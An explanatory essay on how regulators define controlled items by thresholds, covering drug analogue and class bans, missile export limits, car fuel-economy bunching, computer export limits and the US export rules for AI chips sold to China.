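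An analogue law covers drugs that nobody has listed yet, but prosecutors must prove in court that the drug is similar to a controlled one. DEA has said that relying on the analogue law may control a drug less effectively than listing it. A 2017 bill, described in a U.S. House report, would have created a new schedule for substances with a similar structure and an "actual or predicted" effect, but it did not become law.

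### Whole chemical families

In February 2018 the DEA put a class of "fentanyl-related substances" into Schedule I for two years. The definition starts from fentanyl and specifies which parts of the molecule may differ and how, so it also covers drugs that nobody has made yet. A chemist can determine whether a substance meets the definition by looking at its structure, which often isn't possible with the "substantially similar" standard.

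The class contains thousands of chemicals, and researchers don't know what many of them do. The Congressional Research Service thinks this is probably why DEA never made the control permanent through its ordinary procedure. Congress extended the temporary order several times, then wrote the class into the statute in July 2025 through the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), known as the HALT Fentanyl Act. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances in the class as a guide for the public, but a substance that fits the definition is controlled even if the list omits it.

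China, a major source of fentanyl and its analogues, brought the whole family under control in May 2019. Fentanyl analogues became less common in the US drug supply after the American and Chinese controls, but it is hard to tell how much of the decline the controls caused. By then, traffickers in Mexico were making fentanyl itself on a large scale and had less need for substitutes. US deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to about 74,000 in 2022, mostly because of illicit fentanyl, which was already controlled. Class control can stop suppliers from avoiding the law with new analogues, but it does little to stop suppliers who are willing to break the law by selling the original drug.

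Other suppliers moved to a different family, the nitazenes, which are synthetic opioids that chemists developed as possible painkillers in the 1950s. They are not structurally related to fentanyl, so no definition based on fentanyl's structure covers them. They began to spread in Europe and North America in 2019, the year of China's control, and all seven of the new opioids first reported to the European Union Drugs Agency in 2024 were nitazenes. Britain banned them as a family in January 2025, and China followed in July. The timing fits substitution but doesn't prove it, since dealers had other reasons to look for new opioids, including fears of a heroin shortage after the Taliban banned opium growing in 2022.

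The EU drugs agency recorded 101 substances reported in Europe for the first time in 2014, 26 in 2023 and 47 in 2024. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime had recorded a total of more than 1,200 new substances worldwide by the end of 2023. The European decline is consistent with broader bans making it less rewarding to redesign drugs, but there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the bans. The counts also depend on what laboratories look for, and they don't measure harm, since a new opioid that kills hundreds of people counts the same as a substance that is seized once and never seen again.

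Critics of the US fentanyl definition argue that it misses both unrelated opioids and chemical changes that the drafters left out. One alternative is to define opioids by their effects in the body. A 2019 bill, the Modernizing Drug Enforcement Act, would have added to Schedule I the drugs that activate the mu opioid receptor, the main target of opioids in the brain. A supplier could not escape that definition by switching to nitazenes, which activate the same receptor. Morphine also activates it, so such a definition needs careful exceptions for medicines.

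### Defining drugs by their effect

Britain went furthest with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which took effect that May. It bans the production, supply and import of any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect" in a person who consumes it, unless the substance is exempt. A substance has this effect if it changes a person's mental functioning or emotional state "by stimulating or depressing the person's central nervous system". That definition alone would cover beer and coffee, so the Act exempts alcohol, caffeine, nicotine, ordinary food and medicines, along with drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971.

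The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines a substance by its harm-related effect instead of its chemical structure. Redesign can't easily defeat this definition, because a chemist who removes the effect also removes what customers are paying for. But prosecutors can't demonstrate the effect directly in court, so they rely on proxies, matching the seized substance to a reference sample and using laboratory tests of how the compound behaves. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), defendants argued that such tests could not prove that synthetic cannabinoids were psychoactive, but the Crown Courts ruled against them.

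The first problems came from the exemptions. Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is a medical anaesthetic that people also inhale from small canisters for fun. Judges dismissed two early prosecutions because they considered it an exempt medicine, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures* reports. In *Chapman & Ors, R v* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that whether nitrous oxide is exempt depends on the particular product. Canisters that were not made for medical use and that sellers intended purely for recreation were not exempt.

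The longest dispute has been over "poppers", liquids called alkyl nitrites that people inhale for a brief high and to relax their muscles. They are particularly popular with gay men. The BBC's *Ministers decide not to ban 'poppers'* reports that before the Act took effect, the MP Crispin Blunt, who used poppers himself, tried to have them exempted and called a ban "fantastically stupid".

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), which gives the government scientific advice, said in March 2016 that only substances acting directly on the brain were psychoactive under the Act, which excluded poppers. Poppers widen blood vessels, and the ACMD thought that the high came from the extra blood flowing to the brain. It called this effect indirect because those vessels lie outside the barrier that separates the brain from the bloodstream. The Home Office minister, Karen Bradley (2016), accepted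 the advice and asked law enforcement agencies to follow it. She also ended a review of whether to exempt poppers, because ministers can exempt only substances that meet the definition.

The Act does not distinguish between direct and indirect effects. Just before the *Chapman* hearing, defendants in the nitrous oxide cases produced a report from the pharmacologist David Nutt arguing that the gas also worked largely indirectly. The Court of Appeal refused to admit it, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017). In *R v Rochester* the following year, the same court ruled that nitrous oxide was psychoactive, and the government and the ACMD took the judgment to mean that indirect effects count too.

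In *Alkyl nitrites* (2024), a letter to the Home Secretary, the ACMD therefore accepted that the Act now appears to cover people who supply poppers for their psychoactive effects. It knew of no prosecutions, but recommended exempting poppers by name. Doing so in 2016 would have been safer. The ACMD's original reading kept poppers, which few people wanted to ban, outside the Act, but it also narrowed the definition for every other drug with an indirect effect. That reading lasted only until a court considered one of those drugs.

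The uncertainty may also have made poppers more dangerous. Sellers label them as room deodorisers, nail polish remover or boot cleaner to avoid being covered by the law, often with a warning not to inhale. ACMD's *Alkyl nitrites (“poppers”)* warns that this confuses users and may lead some to swallow the liquid, which is much more hazardous than inhaling it. If poppers are exempted, the council wants the government to make sure that other rules prevent sales to children, because the 2016 Act repealed an older offence of supplying intoxicating inhalants to people under 18.

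### Whether the UK ban worked

Parliament wanted to end open sales, stop the "cat and mouse" game with new drugs, and reduce use and harm. The Home Office compared evidence from before and after the Act. The ban covered the whole country at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not conclusively attribute any change to the Act.

Open sales largely stopped. Six months after the Act took effect, police forces had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold the drugs and 31 specialist "head shops" that had closed. Some of this decline came before the Act. One officer said that 14 of the 24 shops in his area had closed before police could deliver their warning letters, and a separate operation in Scotland had almost ended the retail trade before the Act began. The approaching ban may have driven some of the closures, but earlier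 work by police and trading standards officials makes its effect harder to isolate.

Adult use of the new drugs fell considerably, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took them. The Home Office thought the Act was probably responsible for much of the fall, since overall drug use had not fallen and survey respondents did not seem less willing to admit using the new drugs. Use among children under 16 did not change significantly, and nitrous oxide use seemed unaffected. Synthetic cannabinoid use remained widespread in prisons and in some cases increased. Deaths linked to new drugs fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland.

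New substances also kept appearing, although the evidence came from a small number of samples. The Home Office suggested two reasons. First, chemists also design drugs for other countries, where a new molecule may still be legal. Second, a drug covered only by the 2016 Act carries lower penalties in Britain than one controlled under the 1971 Act, and possessing it outside prison is not an offence. Redesigning a drug no longer makes it legal to sell in Britain, but it can still lower the penalty for selling it.

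The Home Office concluded that most of the Act's main aims appeared to have been achieved. The campaign group Transform drew the opposite conclusion from the same review. Its *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) called the Act an extensive failure because the trade had moved to street dealers, new drugs kept coming, and use among children and homeless people had not fallen. The Home Office has the better case on shops and young adults, and Transform has the better case on new drugs and the most vulnerable users. Closing shops through a legal definition is much easier than changing what dependent users buy from dealers.

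The broad ban didn't make the older list unnecessary either. Ministers brought a new generation of synthetic cannabinoids under the 1971 Act in December 2016 and another 29 drugs in June 2017. The two laws also work badly together. In December 2016, the ACMD recommended temporary bans on several drugs under the 1971 Act. A minister refused because the bans would have removed the drugs from the 2016 Act, and only the 2016 Act would have made possessing them in prison an offence. In September 2026, *Response letter from Sarah Jones to the ACMD* (Jones, 2026) was still responding to the council's advice on one drug family, the synthetic cathinones.

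### The cost of breadth

Broader definitions catch harmless substances as well. Critics said the UK Act was vague enough to ban scented pillows (Sommers, 2016, *Poppers can't fall under legal highs ban as they're not psychoactive*). Two years later, the Home Office said that it knew of no harm to exempt activities or to trade in exempt products, and that the list of exemptions had not needed amending. This is reassuring about food and medicine, but less so about poppers, whose legal position the government had to ask its advisers to sort out in 2020.

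The US fentanyl class poses a harder problem because it includes substances that may be inactive and others that might be medically useful. Schedule I status makes it more difficult to find out which are which, since researchers must register with the DEA and meet its security rules. Supporters can reply that an undiscovered analogue may be extremely potent, and that waiting for evidence on each one would mean learning of the danger from overdoses. That argument is strong for substances sold to drug users, but it doesn't justify obstructing laboratories, as Congress partly accepted.

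The HALT Fentanyl Act simplifies registration for research that certain federal departments conduct or fund, and for investigational drug studies that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Scientists already registered for Schedule I or II work can start 30 days after notifying DEA. For other applicants, DEA has 45 days to either register them or begin proceedings to refuse. Researchers who are already studying a substance when it enters Schedule I may continue if they hold a Schedule I registration and apply within 90 days. A privately funded laboratory doing early work on a new compound doesn't qualify for the faster registration, although such a laboratory may be where someone discovers that the compound is harmless.

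Even if a laboratory establishes this, the law provides no fast way to act on it. Several rival bills would have created a quicker procedure for removing substances from control if they turn out to pose little risk, but the HALT Fentanyl Act leaves DEA to use its usual one. The Act also applies mandatory minimum sentences to certain offences involving large quantities of any substance in the class. One rival bill, the SAFE Act, would have exempted the class from those sentences and let courts resentence a person convicted over a substance that DEA later removed from control.

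## Missiles, cars and computers built just under a limit

Drug schedules mostly list substances by name or chemical structure. A machine's danger usually depends on a quantity, such as how far a missile flies or how fast a computer calculates, so lawmakers set numerical limits.

### Missiles sold just short of 300 kilometres

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement, begun in 1987, in which 35 states apply a common list of controlled missile equipment through their own export laws. The strictest part of the list, Category I, covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members start from a strong presumption against exporting them.

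The weight is a proxy for a nuclear warhead, which is hard to make light. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter in a handbook on the regime, points out that chemical and biological weapons have no comparable minimum weight. The list therefore also includes missiles that can fly at least 300 kilometres with a lighter payload, but it places them in Category II, where members have more discretion, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

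A missile's range depends on its payload. With a lighter payload, the same engine and fuel bring it to a higher speed, so it flies farther. In a simple model that ignores gravity during the burn and air resistance, a rocket's speed when its fuel runs out is proportional to ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *m*₀ is its mass at launch and *m*₁ its mass once the fuel is gone. Over short distances, range grows with the square of that speed.

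Suppose a seller advertises a missile that carries 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres. It holds 2,000 kilograms of fuel, and its body weighs 1,000 kilograms. With the full payload, *m*₀ is 3,800 and *m*₁ is 1,800. If the buyer fits a 500-kilogram warhead, these masses fall to 3,500 and 1,500, and the range becomes 280 × [ln(3,500/1,500) ÷ ln(3,800/1,800)]², or about 360 kilometres. The missile therefore belongs in Category I, even though its advertised range is below the limit.

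MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) tells governments to take the trade-off between range and payload into account when they review an export. It also specifies how to measure each one. Range is the greatest distance the missile's design allows with full tanks, on the trajectory that takes it farthest, in a standard atmosphere without wind. Operational restrictions and the reach of a data link don't reduce it, so a seller can't get below 300 kilometres by promising that the buyer will fire only at nearby targets.

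Payload means everything the missile carries or delivers that it doesn't use to stay in flight. For a ballistic missile whose warhead section separates, this includes the whole re-entry vehicle with its own guidance equipment, and any decoys that separate from the missile. A seller who counted only the explosive would understate the payload.

Even so, several export missiles have specifications just below the limits. Russia has advertised the Iskander-E, a ballistic missile for foreign buyers, with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. The Russian army's version, the Iskander-M, flies about 500 kilometres. India and Russia developed the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, and for years gave its range as 290 kilometres. Its warhead weighs at most 300 kilograms, well under the Category I limit, so a range below 300 kilometres mattered mainly because Category II begins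 at that distance whatever the payload.

A seller loses little by staying below the limit. The Iskander-E's stated range is 7 percent short of the limit and its payload 4 percent short, which hardly changes what an army can do with it. The seller avoids the presumption against export and can say that the sale respects the regime. India joined the MTCR in 2016 and in 2017 tested a version of the BrahMos that could fly more than 400 kilometres, which suggests that the rules had influenced the missile's earlier stated range.

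A brochure can't show whether a missile is really below the limit. The annex classifies a missile by what it is capable of, and *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* warns that this may differ significantly from the maker's specifications. To check, an outsider would need to know the mass of the fuel and structure and the engine's performance, which armies keep secret. The exporting government is often the only one with the data, and it may want the sale. A missile that really does carry 480 kilograms for 280 kilometres would probably fly more than 300 kilometres with a lighter warhead, which would put it in Category II, though not Category I.

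### Drones caught by a missile rule

The same definition is over-inclusive for large drones. One entry in the annex covers cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones, with the same limits of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres. The American MQ-9 Reaper easily exceeds both limits, although, unlike a missile, it usually flies home after its mission. Crewed fighters such as the F-16 carry heavier loads and can also deliver a nuclear weapon, but the regime excludes them because they have a pilot.

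The counting rules make it harder for a drone to stay below the limits. Under the annex, a drone's range is the distance it can fly one way on its most fuel-efficient flight, so a drone that can travel 200 kilometres out and 200 back has a range of 400. Cameras and other mission equipment count towards its payload. These rules make sense for a one-way weapon but are less suitable for a surveillance aircraft, although someone could still fill one with explosives and send it one way.

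In July 2020 the US government announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II items, even if they exceeded both Category I limits. The other members had not agreed to its earlier proposal for a speed test. In September 2025 it went further and said it would review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed aircraft, though the wording of the annex still had not changed.

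Speed is another proxy. It separates a Reaper from most cruise missiles, and a slow aircraft is easier to shoot down. But cheap propeller-driven drones flying far below 800 kilometres an hour have struck distant targets in Ukraine. Their warheads weighed much less than 500 kilograms, but a larger drone of that kind could deliver a heavy warhead and still stay below the speed threshold.

The United States had a reasonable case that a rule about missiles fitted these aircraft badly, and that buyers could turn to China, which is not a member. The objection is that it corrected the rule by reinterpreting it alone. The MTCR has no court to decide whether a new reading is right, and each member interprets the list for itself, so a government that relaxes the rule for its own drones gives other members an argument for doing the same with their missiles. The United States acted much like a restaurant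 owner who lets a guide dog past his "No dogs allowed" sign, but the rule it reinterpreted was one the members had made together.

### How economists detect products built for a threshold

With two or three missiles, nobody can tell from the specifications alone whether a range like 290 kilometres was chosen for engineering or legal reasons. Cars give better evidence because there are thousands of models. If makers adjust their products to suit a rule, many more products will fall just on the favourable side of its threshold than chance would explain. Economists call this bunching.

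Japan has set fuel-economy standards by weight since 1979. Heavier cars face easier targets, which change in steps. In the targets for 2010, for example, a car just below 1,520 kilograms was assigned 13 kilometres per litre, and one at 1,520 was assigned 10.5. A maker's whole range had to meet the average of its targets, so adding a few kilograms to one car could help the company comply without saving any fuel.

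Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used government data on every new vehicle model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, which covered between about 1,100 and 1,700 configurations a year. They counted the cars in each 10-kilogram band and found more than twice as many at the weight thresholds as at neighbouring weights.

Some cars would have had those weights without any rule. To estimate how many, Ito and Sallee fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the groups at the thresholds. The excess at each threshold is the actual number of cars minus the number the curve predicts. Because the extra cars would otherwise have been lighter, Ito and Sallee then raised the curve over the weights just below each threshold until the total matched the number of cars in the data. They assumed that every extra car had come from the step immediately below, which understates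 the added weight of any car that crossed two steps.

At 1,520 kilograms, they found 285 more configurations than expected, 3.75 times the number the curve predicted. The affected cars had gained about 115 kilograms on average. At 2,020 kilograms, the count was 8.5 times the expected number. Across the market, they estimate that makers had added about 110 kilograms each to about 10 percent of vehicles, roughly a tenth of each vehicle's weight.

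The best evidence that the rule caused the bunching is that the bunching moved to the new thresholds when the government introduced a schedule with more and narrower steps in 2009. Buyers' tastes or standard engine sizes can't easily explain that shift, though they might explain why many cars weigh 1,520 kilograms. The bunching before 2009 reflects the standards alone, but the later bunching may reflect either the standards or a subsidy introduced that year for individual models that met the new targets.

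A heavier car burns more fuel, so this redesign worked against the purpose of the standards. It also made the roads more dangerous, since a heavy car protects its own occupants but does more damage to everyone else. Ito and Sallee used an earlier estimate that an extra 454 kilograms raises a car's lifetime chance of being involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points. For 110 kilograms, the increase is about 0.02 points. With 5 million cars sold a year and a tenth of them affected, this means roughly 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars, at a cost of about $1 billion.

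They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it depends on a large assumption about sales. Their data count every configuration equally, however many cars a maker sells, so the share of cars on the road that the rule affected could be above or below a tenth, depending on how well the altered models sold. The finding that makers added weight is much firmer than the estimate of deaths.

Japan had a reason to vary its targets by weight. A single target for all cars would cost the maker of a large car much more to meet than the maker of a small one, and society would pay more for each litre saved. Weight-based targets therefore did better than a uniform target in Ito and Sallee's simulations, although they also encouraged makers to add weight, which cancelled part of the gain. A uniform target with trading did better still, because it spread the cost without rewarding anyone for adding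 weight. Makers that could save fuel cheaply could exceed the target and sell the surplus to makers with higher costs.

### American steps and slopes

In the United States, *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) studied the Gas Guzzler Tax, which rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls, and the fuel-economy labels that new cars must display. It found that carmakers also adjusted fuel economy itself, precisely enough that their cars' ratings just qualified for more favourable treatment.

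Unlike added weight, a higher mileage rating is at least a change lawmakers wanted, but it may save little fuel. A car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon owes $1,000 in tax, while one rated at 22.5 owes nothing. Over 150,000 miles, the second car saves about 30 gallons. Improving a car from 21.5 to 22.4 would save about 280 gallons over the same distance, but the tax would stay at $1,000. A maker that responds only to the tax will improve cars that are just below a tax threshold and ignore larger fuel savings elsewhere.

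DaimlerChrysler gave its PT Cruiser a flat rear floor and removable seats, which qualified the car as a light truck under the Code of Federal Regulations (2006). CBS News reported that the car's 27 miles per gallon raised the average of a truck fleet that had to reach only 20.7. Regulators later restricted the flat-floor test to vehicles with three rows of seats, and WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* reported that the loophole was gone.

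The new American standards also replaced a flat target with one that falls smoothly as a vehicle's footprint (the area between its wheels) grows. No small change in size shifts the target abruptly, so makers have no reason to cluster their vehicles at one size. They still have a reason to build larger cars, because every increase in size earns a slightly easier target. Ito and Sallee cite an engineering study predicting that growth in footprint would be a major way of meeting tighter standards. Such growth is spread across the whole market, so a histogram can't reveal it. A lack of bunching is therefore good evidence of honest design only where the target changes in steps.

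### Computers that overtook the limit

Missile and car makers change their products to fit a numerical limit, but the American limits on computer exports failed mainly because computers improved so fast. Officials worried that foreign governments would use powerful machines to design nuclear weapons, break codes or manage a battle. They measured power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from the hardware's specifications instead of testing the computer on a real task.

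In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. It later sorted countries into tiers, with stricter limits for those it trusted less. Tier 3 included Russia and China. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, several times raised the maximum speed of the computers that companies could sell to tier 3 without applying for a licence.

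| Date | Limit for tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Before August 1999 | 7,000, civil users |
| August 1999 | 12,300, civil users |
| October 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |

The first two limits come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), the third from a Bureau rule (2000), and the last from the Bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). The 2001 document describes the change as the President's sixth revision of the controls. By 2005 the international limit was 190,000.

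The main pressure on the limit came from ordinary computers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktops in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. If the tier 3 limit had stayed at 7,000, many of them would have needed an export licence. Licensing officers would have had to search through applications for ordinary PCs to find the few machines that mattered, while buyers could have bought similar computers from other countries.

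But the limit rose twelvefold in under 18 months, far faster than processors improved. Officials were also catching up with what companies already sold and relaxing the control itself. The executive branch justified the increases by arguing that the machines were widely available abroad and that restrictions only hurt American firms.

This was drift, and raising the number kept ordinary computers out of the licensing system, but it didn't establish whether a computer at the new limit was safe to sell. A 1997 law required the President to report to Congress 60 days before changing the level for tier 3, and to assess how military uses of the newly released machines would affect national security. By 2000, GAO, Congress's auditing agency, was examining whether the controls still worked. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe complaints that the last several increases had come without enough explanation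 of their security effects. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements.

There is still a good argument for adjusting the limit to the market, because refusing to sell a foreign government a computer it can buy elsewhere prevents no harm. But if officials consider only what is on sale, the limit eventually measures availability instead of danger. Once enough companies make a computer, officials may allow its sale even if a weapons laboratory needs it.

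It was also uncertain how much danger the speed itself posed. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion takes secret computer codes and data from real tests as well as a fast machine. A country without that data would gain less from a supercomputer than one that had tested weapons, which could use it to develop better designs with fewer tests and so hide its progress more easily. The same speed could therefore pose very different risks in different countries, and the tiers captured this only roughly.

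### Many small computers joined together

A second pressure came from buyers who linked ordinary computers into clusters, using a network and software to make them work on parts of the same problem at once. Clusters greatly reduced the cost of high speed. A buyer could link 64 desktops of 10,000 MTOPS each, all far below a limit of 190,000, and get a theoretical speed of 640,000. Even if the network wasted half of that, the cluster would be well over the limit.

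Officials could raise the limit as desktops got faster, but this did not solve the problem of clustering. The limit applied to each computer a company sold, whereas the military value depended on how many the buyer could connect. No limit on a single machine could control the total speed of a cluster that a buyer assembled later. However, a cluster was not always a full substitute for a supercomputer, because some tasks need processors that exchange data constantly, and a slow network holds these back.

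In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula was difficult to calculate and treated groups of cheap processors much like the specially built machines that mattered most for security. The formula also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary processors had come to perform in large quantities for sound and video, and so overstated these processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two.

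The new formula counts only operations on long, 64-bit numbers with a floating decimal point, the kind that scientific simulations use. It also gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × *V* + 0.3 × *N*

*V* is the combined peak speed of a computer's vector processors and *N* that of its non-vector processors, both in trillions of operations per second. The limit on their weighted sum was 0.75. A machine with only vector processors reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and one with only non-vector processors at 2.5 trillion. BIS calls the 0.3 weight on *N* a rough approximation of how the two types compared across a range of applications.

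BIS had considered counting processors, or including the speed of a computer's memory and internal connections. The connections are part of what separates a supercomputer from a loose cluster, so measuring them would have served the rule's purpose better. BIS rejected the alternatives because they raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. It chose a cruder measure that companies could calculate from existing industry standards.

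BIS set the new limit at 0.75 partly because Chinese groups had already built clusters from ordinary parts that ranked among the world's fastest computers. It kept its controls on expensive, specially built systems and removed them from slower, widely available machines. That was realistic, but it meant that the limit could no longer stop a determined buyer from reaching the controlled speed with a cluster, only from buying a single machine that fast.

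That could happen quickly. In the same rule, BIS cited chip manufacturers' projections that processors with a score of 0.0384 would be in production by the end of 2007. Twenty of them add up to 0.768, just over the limit, and a buyer could acquire them in separate computers that were each far below it. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) found that the President's report on the new limit did not fully meet the requirements Congress had set in the 1997 law.

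Regulators who update one prominent number can also overlook others. BIS discovered that it had repeatedly raised the main limit without updating a 500 MTOPS figure in a provision on how quickly officials had to process licences. Another control, a unilateral US anti-terrorism measure, began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s. In 2006 BIS converted that limit into the new units but kept it at the same low level.

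The formula was a better match for the machines that worried officials in 2006, because nuclear simulations rely on 64-bit arithmetic. But AI training came to rely on operations on shorter numbers, which BIS had excluded. This is one reason BIS's current limits on AI chips use another measure.

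## AI chips: which property to limit

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of low-precision numbers on many chips that keep exchanging results. When BIS decided in 2022 to slow China's progress in AI, its formula for supercomputers was of little help, so it had to choose a new property to limit. It has since changed that property several times, often after a chipmaker designed a product to fit just under the previous limit.

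### Calculating speed and links between chips

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS said it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for modernising its military, including developing nuclear weapons, and for intelligence gathering and surveillance.

The 2022 definition required both links of 600 gigabytes a second or more to other chips and a minimum calculating speed. The chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Multiplying by the number of bits means that a maker gains nothing by quoting the speed for a different length of number. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can typically perform 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give 4,800.

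Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which multiplied by 16 gives 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS evidently set both limits with that chip in mind. But a chip that fell below either limit escaped the rule. Customers mainly pay for calculating speed, so Nvidia reduced link speed, first in the A800 and then in the H800, a version of the newer H100 with links cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Nvidia made the first change quickly. The US government told the company about the limits in a letter in late August 2022, and in November the company told Reuters that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter.

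Including links in the definition made sense because developers divide the training of a large model among hundreds or thousands of chips. The chips have to combine their results at every step, and slow links leave them idle. The condition on links also made the definition less over-inclusive by exempting gaming chips, which calculate fast but usually work alone. However, it let makers avoid the rule at little expense by slowing the links.

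### What Chinese developers trained on the H800

The best evidence of how much harm remained after the redesign comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the company stated that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s in 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days for the whole cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed close to the leading American models of the time, and the company built its reasoning model R1 on it. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that it had used 512 H800s for three weeks to put its M1 model through reinforcement learning, a late stage of training.

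The developers reported these figures themselves. American officials have alleged that DeepSeek also had access to H100s, while Nvidia has maintained that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s.

The slower links did constrain how DeepSeek trained V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the company's engineers avoided a common way of splitting each layer of a model across several chips during training, because it depends on fast links. V3 sends each piece of text to only a few of its many specialised sub-networks, and the engineers restricted the choice so that the data went to no more than four servers. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip, or 15 percent, to manage traffic between chips. The slower links can't account for all of that, since a cluster of H100s would also have to use some capacity for communication.

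DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. His complaint supports the view that export controls hurt Chinese developers, but it is weaker evidence that the limit on link speed did, because BIS had also banned the H800 by then, and a shortage of chips is a different handicap from slow links. DeepSeek's results show that a skilled team could train a strong model on the redesigned H800, but not what the same team would have achieved with many more chips.

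The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) had already written in its October 2023 revision that some chips outside the original definition could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In the terms of the scooter example, *H′*/*H* was close to 1.

By then, a gap in the definition had given Chinese companies a year to stockpile chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. When businesses complained that the 2022 controls had taken effect too quickly, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

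### Speed per chip and per square millimetre

The 2023 revision removed link speed from the definition of a controlled chip. (The rule was complicated enough to confuse its own drafters. In reply to a comment, BIS stated that it was keeping the link condition there, but the new definition doesn't contain one.)

BIS also replaced its measure of speed. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule didn't define an "operation" and that the industry had no agreed meaning for the word. The new measure, total processing performance (TPP), counts only the step that dominates AI work, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third:

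TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

The factor of 2 in the TPP formula follows the industry's habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives. The speed used is the highest the maker claims in a manual or brochure, excluding the gain some chips get from skipping zeros, which can double the advertised figure.

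A chip maker could avoid a limit on TPP alone by dividing a design into smaller chips. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so if its design were divided into four, each chip would have about 3,960, well under the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could get the original computing power by purchasing four. To prevent buyers from combining many small data-centre chips to match the restricted ones, BIS added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its applicable die area in square millimetres. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and the applicable area includes every logic die made with modern, non-planar transistors. Each smaller chip would have a quarter of the H100's TPP on a quarter of its area, so the density would stay the same.

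For chips that companies design or market for data centres, BIS combined the two measures as follows:

| Treatment for China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, normally refused | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence, normally refused | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notification | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Advance notification | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

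Both the A800 and the H800 needed a licence under these limits. Nvidia then designed three more data-centre chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The next table compares them with the H100, using peak 16-bit speeds and commonly published die areas.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
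| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 |
| L20 | 119.5 | 119.5 × 16 = 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 |
| L2 | 96.5 | 96.5 × 16 = 1,544 | 294 | 5.25 |

The 2 is already in these speeds, since specifications count the multiplication and the addition as two operations.

The H20's TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400, where the notification tier begins for chips of its density. The L20's TPP is above 1,600, so it would fall into that tier at a density of 3.2, but its density is 2 percent lower. The L2 is dense enough for the tier, but its TPP is 3.5 percent below 1,600. Three chips are too few for the statistical test that economists applied to Japanese cars. Still, each chip is just below a different threshold, which would be unlikely if engineers had ignored the rule.

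The H20's treatment also depends on how the rule counts area. Nvidia made the chip from the same large die as the H100 and disabled much of its calculating capacity. The unused silicon still counts towards the area, which lowers the density. On a die of 740 square millimetres or less, the same TPP would give a density of at least 3.2, and BIS would have required notification. The limit therefore gives makers a reason to waste silicon. That may be tolerable, since a buyer who wants the calculating speed of one H100 needs almost seven H20s, each with a full-size die, and has to power and connect them all.

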